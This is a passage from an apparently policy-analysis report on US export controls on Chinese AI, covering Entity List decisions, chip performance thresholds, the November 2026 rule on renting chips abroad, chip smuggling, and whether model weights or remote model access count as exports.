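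Zhipu's experience suggests that a listing would have deprived DeepSeek of some equipment and caused it some inconvenience. It would not have kept DeepSeek's models from criminals, because anyone can obtain these models without dealing with the company. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, according to public reports cited by the House committees.

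Some of the other companies may matter more. CXMT is China's largest memory chipmaker, and memory is now the scarcest part of a Chinese AI chip. A listing could also harm CXMT far more than an AI developer, because a chip factory depends on imported machines and spare parts. At least 75 of the companies whose listings were awaiting publication worked on advanced semiconductors, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Reuters' sources also described dozens of firms that officials had identified for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and several that had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland.

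Listing obscure companies like these also warns suppliers about them. An American parts maker has heard of DeepSeek and can make its own enquiries, but without a listing it may ship parts in good faith to a small Shenzhen trading company that supplies drone factories.

### Thirteen months without an addition

BIS added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, according to a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found no additions between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. The contrast is especially sharp for Chinese companies, of which BIS listed more than 150 in 2023 and more than 240 in 2024, according to Global Trade Alert's *Department of Commerce expands Entity List to include affiliates of listed entities* (2025).

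A list like this goes out of date quickly, because buyers change their names and use new intermediaries. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each time. The government also relies on the list for much of its enforcement work. Six of the seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 arose from Entity List violations.

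BIS resumed additions on 23 November 2026, listing seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including the data-centre operator Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say any had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would seek every legal remedy.

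The circumstances do not suggest that BIS has resumed routine listings. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and BIS acted about two weeks after a scandal over the company's links with Nvidia became public. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said Commerce still had to explain to Congress "why this took so long", according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). All seven companies are outside China, and they do not include DeepSeek or CXMT.

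Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to a source quoted by The Business Times. Its listing may therefore limit a Chinese developer's computing power more than Zhipu's did, since Alibaba also trains AI models. BIS targeted the supply of rented chips that developers depend on, rather than the developer itself.

### The affiliates rule

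For most of its history, the Entity List covered only the companies it named. A listed company could order through a new subsidiary, and the supplier needed no licence unless the listed parent was itself a party to the deal. BIS therefore had to name Huawei's affiliates one by one. Zhipu's entries have the same weakness because they cover only the ten companies they name.

BIS tried to close the gap on 29 September 2025. Under BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), the restrictions would apply automatically to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies. Listed companies' stakes would be added together, so a chip distributor owned 30 percent by one and 25 percent by another would face the same licence requirements as its owners. A significant minority stake would not trigger the restrictions, but exporters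 would have to treat it as a warning sign and investigate. Kessler said the bureau was closing loopholes that had undermined national security.

The rule extended the controls to an estimated 20,000 companies in China, according to Koren and Spicher. That is roughly eighty times as many as BIS had listed there in 2024. The rule also moved work from the government to exporters, who would have to trace the owners of every Chinese customer.

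China retaliated on 9 October 2025, when its commerce ministry announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American defence, car and chip companies need and that China largely supplies. China had other grievances besides the affiliates rule, as the two governments were also fighting over tariffs. At the end of the month Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. BIS suspended the affiliates rule, then only about six weeks old, for a year from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and Commerce paused other export control actions affecting China.

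When the year ran out, BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule by two months, to 10 January 2027, in a notice that gave no reason. China extended two of its own suspensions for the same period. One, reported in Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), covers 16 American organisations that China had barred from receiving dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). The other, reported in Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026), covers 11 American companies that China had barred from trade and new investment. China imposed both bans in April 2025, months before the affiliates rule, so they were not a response to it. But the matching extensions suggest that both governments now treat their blacklists as part of a single trade bargain. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce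 gains breathing room* (2026) interpreted the American extension the same way.

### Using a blacklist as a bargaining chip

Critics of the pause argue that it has turned a security measure into a trade concession. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". The criticism is persuasive because the threat of listing deters a company only if the company's own conduct determines whether it is listed. If selling restricted chips to a military laboratory usually led to a listing, a distributor in Shenzhen would have to weigh the profit against the loss of its American suppliers. If listings depend on the state of the trade talks, the distributor may escape punishment when relations are good and be punished when they are bad, whatever it sells.

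Beijing has learned that retaliation can get an American rule suspended within weeks, which gives it a reason to retaliate again. It did so in June 2026, after the United States added Chinese firms to a separate list of companies linked to China's military. China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026).

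Defenders of restraint can answer that it protected the supply of Chinese rare earths, which American manufacturers cannot quickly replace, much as ZTE could not replace Qualcomm's processors. A prolonged cut-off could have stopped production of weapons and chips. In exchange, the United States gave up measures that it can reinstate at any time. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the withheld listings, if real, a positive signal for relations. Calmer relations may also help the two governments cooperate on dangers from AI that neither can manage alone.

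Leaving DeepSeek off the list was probably a small concession, because the general chip controls already restrict its most important import. Suspending the affiliates rule and not listing chip smugglers and drone suppliers were larger concessions, because the rule and the listings would have made existing controls harder to evade. Officials could have kept adding smugglers while leaving off well-known companies, although Beijing might have objected to those listings too.

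Secrecy also wasted some of the list's leverage. An approved but unpublished listing could have served as a warning to DeepSeek to stop using shell companies, but only if someone had told the company about the listing and what it had to do to stay off the list. There is no public sign that anyone did so.

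## Chip controls and rented computing power

Being put on the Entity List changed little for Zhipu because BIS had already restricted the chips Chinese developers most want. BIS introduced those restrictions in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since, often because Nvidia had designed a chip to fit just inside the limits or Chinese buyers had found a way round them. The widest gap, open until November 2026, allowed a Chinese company that could not get a licence to import an advanced chip to rent the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia.

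### Thresholds, and chips designed to stay below them

The BIS rule of 7 October 2022 targeted China as a whole. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, one purpose was to strangle China's AI and supercomputing industries by cutting off their supply of high-end chips. CSIS argued that controls on the Chinese military alone could not work, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the armed forces the best commercial technology.

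Under that rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip exceeded two limits at once. The first was a processing score of 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

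Nvidia responded by slowing the connection between its chips without changing their processing score. Its A800 and H800, made for the Chinese market, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second and needed no licence. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* found two mistakes in the design of the 2022 controls. BIS had underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, and it had relied too heavily on connection speed, which a manufacturer could understate or let the buyer adjust after the sale.

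BIS corrected the second mistake in October 2023. It dropped connection speed as a test and added "performance density", as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explained. Performance density is the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) controlled any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also controlled weaker chips if they were dense enough, with one of the lower limits set at a TPP of 2,400.

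Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. It was poor for training, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB per second) | US treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence since 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence until April 2025 |
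| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

### The H20 letter and the H200 rule

BIS stopped H20 sales without changing any threshold. In April 2025 it sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds, to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on inventory and orders it could no longer use. By July the company was telling customers that the government had promised to grant the licences. The letter let BIS act quickly against a chip that complied with the published rule, but chip designers could no longer tell from that rule what they could sell.

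In January 2026 BIS went further and eased its policy on sales to China of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Until then, applications to export the H200 to China had faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's next-generation B200 does not.

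The exporter has to meet a list of conditions, which the Federal Register text sets out:

- The sale must not delay orders from customers in the United States or divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, so that prohibited parties do not use the chips remotely.
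- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment before export to confirm the chips' performance.

Most of these conditions protect American buyers or verify what is shipped. Only the screening condition and the general ban on military and other prohibited uses cover how the chips are used in China, where American inspectors have little access. No condition requires the buyer to disclose what kind of model it intends to train or how it will test the model for danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticised the policy for giving China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and for creating ambiguity that makes enforcement harder.

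### Chinese-owned companies abroad

The 2023 rule also took ownership into account. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). China is the most important of these countries for the chip trade. The licence requirement therefore applied to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary even if it took delivery in Singapore.

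A drafting accident later put the ownership requirement in doubt. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, also moved the ownership requirement to a different section of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the ownership requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026).

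BIS took a year to answer, saying in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the ownership requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and had stayed in force throughout (BIS, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) stressed that the requirement applies wherever the subsidiary operates. The guidance let genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026).

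The requirement depended on who received the chip. If a Malaysian company bought and kept it, a Chinese company could still easily get around the requirement by using the chip over the internet.

### Why renting was not an export

BIS created the remote access gap before large AI models became a concern. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning was that an export requires an item to move, and a customer who sends data to a distant computer and gets results back receives no chip or controlled code.

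Chinese companies used the gap early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a blacklisted speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. Renting later grew into an industry. Parekh's *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes giant data centres in Malaysia that had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government had chosen most of this system, and for good reasons. Nvidia kept the revenue, and the chips stayed outside China, where a US order could still reach their owners.

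### The November 2026 rule

BIS put its remote-access rule on public display on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. Its main control covers data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies based in arms-embargoed nations. Press reports described the rule in different ways. For example, CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) referred to sales to data centres located in those nations.

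The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule regulates chips and does not classify remote access to them as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country access to a "significant" volume of computing power. The same applies if only the data centre customer's ultimate parent is based there. BIS will review applications case by case.

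"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. A Chinese university group or small company can therefore still rent a smaller cluster. Morrison Foerster notes that operators must add together the capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to work as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading a large cluster over several buildings.

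The control also applies after the original sale. The EAR treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item never moves. If an operator in Jakarta buys chips to serve Indonesian banks and later rents them to a developer in Beijing, that change in end use is a transfer. It needs a licence once the computing power passes the threshold, even if the operator had no part in the original export.

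BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considered them less dangerous. An operator that relies on the exemption will have to know what its tenant is running.

The rule also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption covers only the licence for the five countries, so an American cloud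 company in Johor still needs a licence to give a Chinese developer more than 12 million TPP.

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS also made it harder for foreign factories to treat advanced chips as uncontrolled when the designer is in a country subject to the licence requirement. Otherwise, a Chinese-backed designer in Singapore could have ordered new AI chips from a Taiwanese factory instead of buying Nvidia's.

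AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) describes two grace periods. Qualifying shipments already in transit could continue until 21 December 2026. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

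### One chip's route from California to Johor

If a US company sells a new Nvidia chip to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor, and the data centre rents it to an AI developer based in Hangzhou, different rules apply to the sale and the rental.

| Step | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The US company ships the chip to the Malaysian operator | No licence, unless the seller knew of a prohibited user or use | Licence, because Malaysia is one of the five added countries |
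| The operator rents it to the Hangzhou developer | No licence, because access was not an export | Licence if the centre gives such companies more than 12 million TPP |
| The operator first serves Malaysian customers, then switches to the developer | No licence | Licence above the same threshold, because the use has changed |
| The developer's own Malaysian subsidiary buys the chip | Licence since November 2023 | Licence |
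| Somebody ships the chip from Johor to Hangzhou | Licence, as a re-export to China | Licence |

The rule most affects the first two rows, where a chain of lawful transactions previously let a Chinese developer use a chip it could not import. In a closely similar real case, a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

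Earlier rentals of this kind may carry more legal risk than the "before" column suggests. BIS made assertions about whether they had been legal in the rule's explanatory text, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions significant but contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could now face questions about chips it installed years ago.

### Chips inside the United States, and the bill in Congress

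The rule applies only to exports, re-exports and foreign transfers, so it does not cover a chip that never leaves the United States. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in America and use it from abroad. This has the odd result that a developer in Hangzhou may need a licence for chips in Johor but not for the same chips in Texas, though American officials can more easily inspect or shut off the Texas chips.

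The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would fill that gap. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use, through the internet or a cloud service, of any item subject to the EAR. BIS would no longer have to find a transfer of the chip. Two Republican and two Democratic senators, including Tom Cotton and Ron Wyden, are behind the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act*. In early December Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as pending, so BIS has had to work without the powers it would grant.

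A developer can also stay below the threshold by splitting its rentals, such as 700 H100s from each of twenty unconnected providers. This would help little with training one large model, which needs chips that constantly exchange data, but it could work well for serving customers, since each request needs only a few chips. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

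### Smuggled chips and Megaspeed

SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the estimate implies between 750,000 and a million chips.

Nanos and colleagues support the estimate partly with public trade figures. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. That ratio proves little by itself. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are sent, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Many of those servers are also ordinary machines that anyone may sell.

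The prices are better evidence. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth about $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers could explain. The average jumped in 2026. Licensed H200 sales also began that year, but they probably don't explain the goods arriving from Malaysia, because licensed shipments must leave from the United States after testing. The suspicious trade in public statistics totals at least $11 billion for 2026. The larger 1.5-gigawatt figure is based partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

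The case of the blacklisted operator Megaspeed shows how closely smuggling chips can resemble renting them out. Alibaba's subsidiary paid Megaspeed for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, which BIS's old opinions appeared to allow as long as the chips stayed there. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of sending them on to China, which would have been illegal. An American exporter would have seen the same invoice and delivery address either way.

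Megaspeed also affected the politics. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in early November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive but was back in the post by early December. The Information linked that relationship to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Shortly before the rule appeared, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department counter criticism.

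Businesses reacted before any grace period ended. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The Business Times reported that an index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7 percent from its end-of-October level, to $7.19 an hour, and that Asian data centres were looking for American tenants to replace Chinese ones. A sudden loss of Chinese customers would push rental prices down, though prices move for many other reasons too.

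Even with smuggled chips, China is far behind in computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's 2026 output and all the smuggled chips together equal roughly two or three million H100s, depending on which Nvidia models were smuggled, while Nvidia's output this year equals 23 million. The comparison is crude because it leaves out rented chips and those that China imported legally, and because not all of Nvidia's output goes to American developers. Access to foreign chips still matters a great deal, since the smuggled chips alone probably provide at least as much computing power as a year of Huawei's production.

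### Late models at Z.AI and Moonshot

The first reports of how this affects model development came a week after the rule took effect. Zhipu, now Z.AI, missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by The Business Times. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power.

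The missed November date has an explanation other than the chip rule. One of the sources said that GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), was late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which saves a developer much of the cost of producing good training material itself. The American companies made distillation harder with their own technical defences, which do not depend on BIS or export licences.

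The timing supports this account. The rule came into force on 19 November and gave existing data centres until February to get a licence. It could hardly have delayed a model due in November, though some suppliers did cut off Chinese customers early. The same source expected the rule to cause the next delay. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

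Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast of the chip rule's effect and assumes a total loss of overseas access. BIS may grant some licences, and Moonshot may find chips in China or rent below the threshold. Companies in Moonshot's position might also overstate the damage to get the rule softened, or understate it to reassure investors.

Better evidence should arrive in 2027. If the chip rule is the main cause of the delays, they should be worst after February at developers that rented a lot of computing power abroad, while those that train in China should keep to their schedules. Delays across the industry would point more towards the defences against distillation. The two measures probably reinforce each other, because a developer that can no longer copy a stronger model's answers has to generate and test more material of its own, which takes computing power.

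BIS justified the rule partly by citing catastrophic risks, including the use of advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction. A delay of several months could give defenders time to fix software before a model that can attack it becomes freely available. But whether a customer needs a licence depends on where its parent company is based and how many chips it rents. A Chinese developer renting a thousand chips for medical research needs a licence, even though a careless developer based in Paris can rent a hundred thousand without one.

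### The argument that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure in 2025. A common argument for that view is that Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei and so fund its improvement. Chinese chipmakers have advanced under the controls. The October 2022 rule was meant to keep Chinese factories above 14 to 16 nanometres, but less than a year later SMIC was making the 7-nanometre processor that Huawei's return to phones depended on. CSIS calls this the most dramatic demonstration of China's ability to work around technical thresholds. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's output of AI chips rose by almost 90 percent between 2025 and 2026, while Nvidia's rose by about 30 percent.

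The gap in performance is much larger than those growth rates suggest. Dividing Epoch's estimates of total computing power by the number of chips gives about 0.6 of an H100 for the average Huawei chip in 2026 and 3.9 for the average Nvidia chip. Nvidia's average chip is therefore more than six times as powerful, and Nvidia makes about four times as many chips. Huawei would need to nearly double its output every year for several more years to match what Nvidia makes today.

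The objection also wrongly assumes that Chinese demand currently limits Huawei's output, when Huawei cannot get enough memory or advanced manufacturing capacity to meet that demand. If Nvidia sold another 100,000 H200s in China, Huawei would probably still sell every chip it made, so the sale would mostly add to China's total computing power. This is a strong argument against the January 2026 policy, at least while the shortage lasts.

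The objection is stronger over a longer period. Chip factories take years to build, and investors will be more willing to fund them if they expect Nvidia to remain shut out. The November rule adds to that incentive by making foreign rentals unreliable. A developer that moves its training to China will also have to write software for Chinese chips, which makes its next purchase from Huawei easier. Controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory counteract this by limiting how much Huawei can produce, regardless of what customers will pay. If those controls fail, the bans on selling and renting finished chips will have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market just as they become able to supply it.

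## When access to a model counts as an export

BIS's November 2026 rule restricted the chips used for remote computing but did not call remote use itself an export. Whether remote use is an export is a harder question to avoid with models, because most people use a model without ever possessing it. They send a prompt (a question or instruction) to the developer's servers and receive an answer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before foreigners could use two of its models remotely. Whether such use counts as an export depends on definitions that BIS largely wrote in 2016, before anyone sold access to a frontier model.

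### What the EAR mean by export and release

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export. An item can be a physical good, software or technology, and "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer born in Iran has since become a Canadian citizen, the export is to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons.

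The deemed export rule does not cover object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and software converts it into object code, which a computer runs. Showing a foreign colleague the source code of a controlled program is a deemed export, but giving that colleague a copy of the object code in the same building is not.

A release occurs only when a foreign person learns something. Under section 734.15, this can happen through an inspection of an item that reveals technology or source code, or through a spoken or written exchange of either. BIS explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that a brief look at a machine may reveal nothing, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because, by definition, it reveals nothing. BIS also said that the person who uses a password to copy controlled technology out of a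 database causes the release, rather than the person who stored it there. Anyone who hands over the password knowing that an unlicensed release will follow is also responsible.

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items that need an export licence for some or all destinations. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list falls into a residual class called EAR99, according to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). EAR99 items can go to most buyers in most countries without a licence, though not to embargoed countries or blacklisted companies, or for prohibited uses. BIS does not currently enforce any list entry for model weights.

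### Weights sent abroad, handled in California or posted online

A developer that copies its weights to a server in Frankfurt exports them, even if it owns the server. BIS exempts end-to-end encrypted files, provided nobody outside the sender's and recipient's organisations can decrypt them and nobody stores them in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. But helping a foreign person decrypt the weights requires the same permission as sending them unencrypted.

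It is less clear whether an export occurs when a Canadian engineer handles the same weights in San Francisco. If weights are technology, giving them to the engineer is a deemed export to Canada, but if they are a kind of object code, it is not. Weights resemble object code because a computer runs them and nobody can read them, but lawyers writing about the June order treat them as technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that access to them is probably a release. In 2025, BIS also placed weights in the technology part of its list.

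Copying the weights would count as a release, but merely having permission to open the file would not. A licence requirement for weights would therefore mainly affect a developer's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that such a requirement could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government, and make foreign talent harder to recruit.

These rules do not cover open weights. Under section 734.7, technology or software is "published", and so not subject to the EAR, once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on a public website is enough, and BIS does not count copyright as a restriction. So when an American developer posts a model's weights publicly, a user in Beijing can download them without a licence, and so can Zhipu, even though it is on the Entity List. Sanctions law has a similar exemption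 for informational materials.

In response to a complaint during the 2016 rulemaking, BIS confirmed that publishing technology frees it from control. A developer that needs a licence to send weights to a single foreign company can therefore avoid the requirement by publishing them. Another commenter asked about information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed that the definition did not address this and left it to other laws, so the status of stolen weights posted online is unclear.

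The exemption for published material has exceptions. Under Section 734.7, some encryption software stays controlled even when published, as do computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun. BIS could try to add dangerous model weights to those exceptions, but it would then face First Amendment objections. According to Harvard Law Review, the exemption partly reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

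Harvard Law Review suggests that the exemption might also protect a closed model that a developer has made widely available to the public. The regulation's examples of publishing include subscriptions open to anyone, but a chatbot subscriber receives answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A developer would struggle to argue both that it has published its model and that its users never receive it.

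### The attempt to put weights on the list

BIS has put model weights on its control list only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office. BIS justified this partly on the grounds of catastrophic risk, citing assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyber attacks.

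The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's abilities. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If developers get 40 percent of that speed in practice, 30,000 of these chips would take a little over three months to reach the threshold. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models then available, so the rule would have affected only future models.

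The rule would have required a licence to export such weights to any country. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could have received them without one if they kept the weights in a facility that met set security standards. For companies based elsewhere, BIS would have reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial. The rule exempted deemed exports to permanent employees of companies based in the allied group. It also covered weights produced abroad on controlled chips, so a model trained in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia hardware could have come under US jurisdiction.

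Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the rule covered weights and left open whether a model as such is technology. The rule did not control prompts, so even in its most ambitious rule on AI, BIS did not require a license for foreigners' ordinary use of a model.

BIS exempted open weights partly because published material was already outside the EAR. Another Commerce agency, NTIA, which advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, had also recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the option to restrict them later. The exemption had little downside at the time because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones.

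The entry also excluded any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that this threshold could "float upwards" as open models improved. This made sense because withholding a closed model achieves little if an equally good one is free. But it would have let a Chinese company loosen the controls on American weights by publishing a strong enough model of its own. Zhipu's open releases in 2026 show that this was realistic.

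Companies could also build closed models on open ones, and these stayed outside the entry unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. A bank that adapted a large open model to its own documents would have fallen far below both figures.

No developer ever had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Many later accounts say the rule was rescinded, but in June 2026 both Mayer Brown and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* still described a decision not to enforce it. Either way, BIS was left with no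 working list entry for weights and no published standard for deciding which models are dangerous enough to control.

### The case that prompting is not an export

Harvard Law Review argues against treating a prompt as an export, in part because the user receives only text. The developer's servers run the model, and a person who asks Claude a question doesn't see its weights, architecture or source code. If an export requires an item to leave the country, and a deemed export requires someone to reveal technology or source code, then the model itself has been neither exported nor deemed exported.

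BIS has also long treated computing over a network as a service. Companies rented out chips abroad on the basis of its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied on them widely. In 2016 BIS confirmed that the EAR do not control services as such, except for certain work by US persons on missiles and on biological or chemical weapons, and for servicing an item connected with a violation of the rules.

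The remaining premise is that potential access does not count as release. A user might be able to work out something about a model by questioning it for long enough, but the developer has revealed nothing until the user does so.

The argument about what the user receives is the strongest, since it rests on the text of the regulation. The advisory opinions are weaker support. They concerned customers who ran calculations or software on someone else's computers, whereas a frontier model can supply expert knowledge the customer lacked. BIS could also change its position, although it would have to explain why. The argument from potential access does not quite fit, because a foreign user actually uses the model. The government could call a long series of prompts an "inspection" that reveals how the model works. The developer would have to reply that watching something perform differs from learning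 how to make it, much as BIS accepted that seeing a machine may reveal none of the technology behind it.

### Distillation

Distillation is the best reason to doubt that reply. A rival can reproduce much of a model's ability by training on the model's answers, without access to the weights. If an export control is meant to keep a capability from rivals, it seems odd to restrict the weights but ignore distillation.

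Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a release, just as the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code one. Recovering source code from object code is slow and difficult but possible, and BIS still does not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export.

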